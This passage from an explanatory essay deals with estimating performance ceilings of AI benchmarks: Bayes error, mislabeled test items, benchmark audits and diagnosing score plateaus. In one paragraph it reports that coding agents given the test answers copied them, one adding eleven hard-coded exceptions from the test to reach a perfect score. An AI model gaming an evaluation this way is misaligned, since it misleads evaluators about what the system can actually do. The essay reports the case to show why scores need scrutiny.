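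Ishida and colleagues got a lower figure for the ICLR conference. Using the reviewers' average scores, they estimated a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. Their estimate covers a different conference and also uses different inputs, because the scores already reflect which reviewers a paper happened to get and what they thought of it. Neither figure measures how often a committee accepts a bad paper, since two committees can agree and both be wrong.

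People who transcribe speech disagree about where words begin and end, as well as about which words they heard. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) cites a study in which four transcribers chose exactly the same point for only 43% of word boundaries and placed the boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average. Zolkepli argues that a program has reached human agreement when it places 80% to 90% of boundaries within 20 to 25 milliseconds of the human ones, and that "beyond that a benchmark measures its annotators."

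### When the test is wrong

Errors in a test can produce a ceiling that has nothing to do with the task. Zolkepli found that saving telephone-quality recordings in the MP3 format delayed the sound by 138 milliseconds, more than the average error of any program he tried on clear speech. If a researcher scored programs on such files against the word boundaries from the original recordings, even a program that located every word perfectly would appear 138 milliseconds late.

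Wrong labels are a more common problem. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited ten of the most widely used test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. For ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the figure was at least 6%. They used a program to flag labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, and people who checked the flagged labels found that about half were wrong. On the corrected items, smaller models often did better than larger ones, probably because the larger ones had learned to reproduce the mistakes.

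Test makers now audit their questions more carefully, and an audit can remove a large share of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, set out to write questions that are easy for people but that AI models sometimes get wrong, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed and that enough people could solve, which left 251 groups of similar questions. A quality audit then removed 115 of these groups, mostly because a question was ambiguous, its official answer was wrong or the automatic grader had trouble with it.

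Selecting questions that models fail probably made this worse, because good models reliably "fail" questions whose official answers are wrong. The filter therefore keeps bad questions along with hard ones. Without the audit, models would have appeared to reach a ceiling far below 100%.

On the questions that remained, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. People working alone with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on the original question in each group, and the reviewers attributed all 50 wrong answers to human slips. Human error would therefore be a poor estimate of Bayes error even on this test, from which the researchers had already removed the questions people found hardest.

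### A worked audit

Suppose a system scores 94% on a test of 1,000 items, and newer versions do no better. Auditors check the 60 items marked wrong and find that 35 were mislabeled and the system had answered them correctly. Another 15 are ambiguous, and the system made real mistakes on the other 10.

| Stage of the audit | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 940 of 1,000 | 94.0% |
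| After correcting the 35 labels | 975 of 1,000 | 97.5% |
| After removing the 15 ambiguous items | 975 of 985 | 99.0% |
| After also checking items marked correct | about 956 of 985 | about 97.1% |

A second system solves 6 of the 10 real mistakes. If it gets them right every time, and not by luck, those 6 items contain enough information to answer them. That leaves 4 of the original 60 items that might be impossible, and the audit can't show whether they are.

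The last row of the table is there because the first three can only raise the score. Among the 940 items marked correct, some may have wrong labels that the system happened to match, perhaps because it learned from data with the same mistakes. If the auditors check 200 of these at random and find 4 wrong labels, the full 940 probably contain about 19. Those are real errors, and counting them gives a score of about 97.1%. (With only 4 in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 47.)

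Checking only the errors also makes comparisons unfair if auditors review one system's mistakes but not its rival's, because only the first system can gain credit. Even careful researchers tend to check only the errors. Kelly and colleagues, for example, had a second AI model review the answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and it judged about 3% of them possibly right. They report no similar review of the answers marked right.

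### What building a system can prove

Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people would find out where the ceilings are only by building the systems. Building a system can establish a lower bound. If the system reliably scores 90%, the ceiling is at least 90%.

However, a score is only informative if the system didn't copy the test answers. Dai and colleagues gave some coding agents access to those answers, and several of these agents got every answer right on tasks where the ceiling was below 100%. One had found the real rule for spotting hidden letters and then added a list of eleven exceptions copied from the test. Its accuracy was 96.2% when scored against the true probabilities instead of the recorded answers, while a program that didn't copy answers could have reached 98.2%.

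No number of working systems can prove an upper limit, because the next one might do better. Upper limits have come from theory (Lorenz's limit on weather forecasts), repeated measurement (the two NeurIPS committees), and proof (checkers). So Amodei's "only" is too strong. The NeurIPS organizers didn't need to train a model to learn that about a quarter of their decisions could have gone the other way.

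But outside mathematics and games, these upper limits rest on assumptions that may be wrong, and strong systems are the best way to test them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares several ways of estimating the limit for GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labeled by emotion. The best model in one comparison was wrong 38.2% of the time. A conservative estimate put the lowest possible error at about 15%, which would make about 39% of the model's error irreducible. Another estimate put the lowest possible error slightly above the model's own, which would make all of its error irreducible. Both estimates used the same labels but treated the noise in them differently. The paper concludes that at least about a third of the error is irreducible. A new model with a true error of 30% would immediately rule out the higher estimate,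 while more analysis of the same labels might never do so.

The ceiling is easiest to locate when a strong system's error is close to an independent estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error possible. Ishida and colleagues collected votes on small gray pictures of clothing, for the task of separating shirts, dresses and coats from everything else. They estimated a Bayes error of about 3.5% from the votes, and a simple neural network had an error of about 3.9% against labels drawn from the same votes. If both figures are right, the ceiling for these labels is between 96.1% and 96.5%, so bigger models won't help much.

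### Finding the cause of a plateau

Researchers can't tell from a flat curve whether the ceiling is near unless they have an independent estimate of it. OpenAI's loss, for example, barely moved from 2023 to 2025 and then fell sharply. Researchers can find out why a score has stopped rising by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the score moves.

| Change | Likely cause if the score rises | What could still be wrong if it doesn't |
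|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Too few examples | The missing pattern may never appear in this source |
| A larger model or longer training | Too little capacity or unfinished training | The design may be unable to express the rule |
| Richer inputs | The old inputs left something out or made it hard to extract | The system may not know how to use the new inputs |
| Corrected labels | The test was marking right answers wrong | The labels may be fine and the system at fault |
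| An independent design | The old design had a blind spot | Both designs may share the same weakness |

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), about classifiers that can decline to answer, lists similar remedies for each source of error. It suggests watching the loss on both training data and new data to detect unfinished training, and collecting several labels for each item to measure irreducible noise.

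Changing one thing at a time may reveal only the next obstacle. In the clerk's coin task, a system that receives only coin A and can only weight its inputs and add them up scores 50%. A better design alone leaves the score at 50%, so a researcher might conclude that the original design wasn't limiting the score. Adding coin B to the original system raises the score to 72.5%. The better design then raises it to 95%, and correcting the clerk's mistakes raises it to 100%.

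Richer inputs can also raise the ceiling much more than they raise the score. The ceiling was highest when Dai and colleagues revealed all the relevant factors in their credit and peer review worlds. But the methods tested had only 50 examples to learn from, and they fell furthest short of the ceiling in this case.

Varying how much a model reasons before answering offers another quick test. Kelly and colleagues counted a group of questions as passed only if the model answered every question correctly on every attempt, 16 attempts in all. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55% of the groups on mathematics and following rules with little reasoning, and 97.5% with a lot. On groups that depended on vision, its pass rate rose only from 67% to 70%. Too little computation therefore explained most of the shortfall on mathematics and following rules, but hardly any of the shortfall on vision.

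The flat result for vision may not reflect a limit in the pictures themselves, even though different models tended to fail on the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question about the positions of objects. The group made 78 errors in 108 attempts at that question, and only 11 errors on the other three questions combined. But the models all learned in similar ways from similar data, so testing 18 of them is like testing far fewer independent designs.

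People are a more independent comparison. If the pictures were too unclear, people should struggle with them too, but vision was the category where people did best and the models did worst. Across the narrower question types, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models (correlation −0.64). Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed. Most of the pictures contained the information, but the models didn't extract it reliably.
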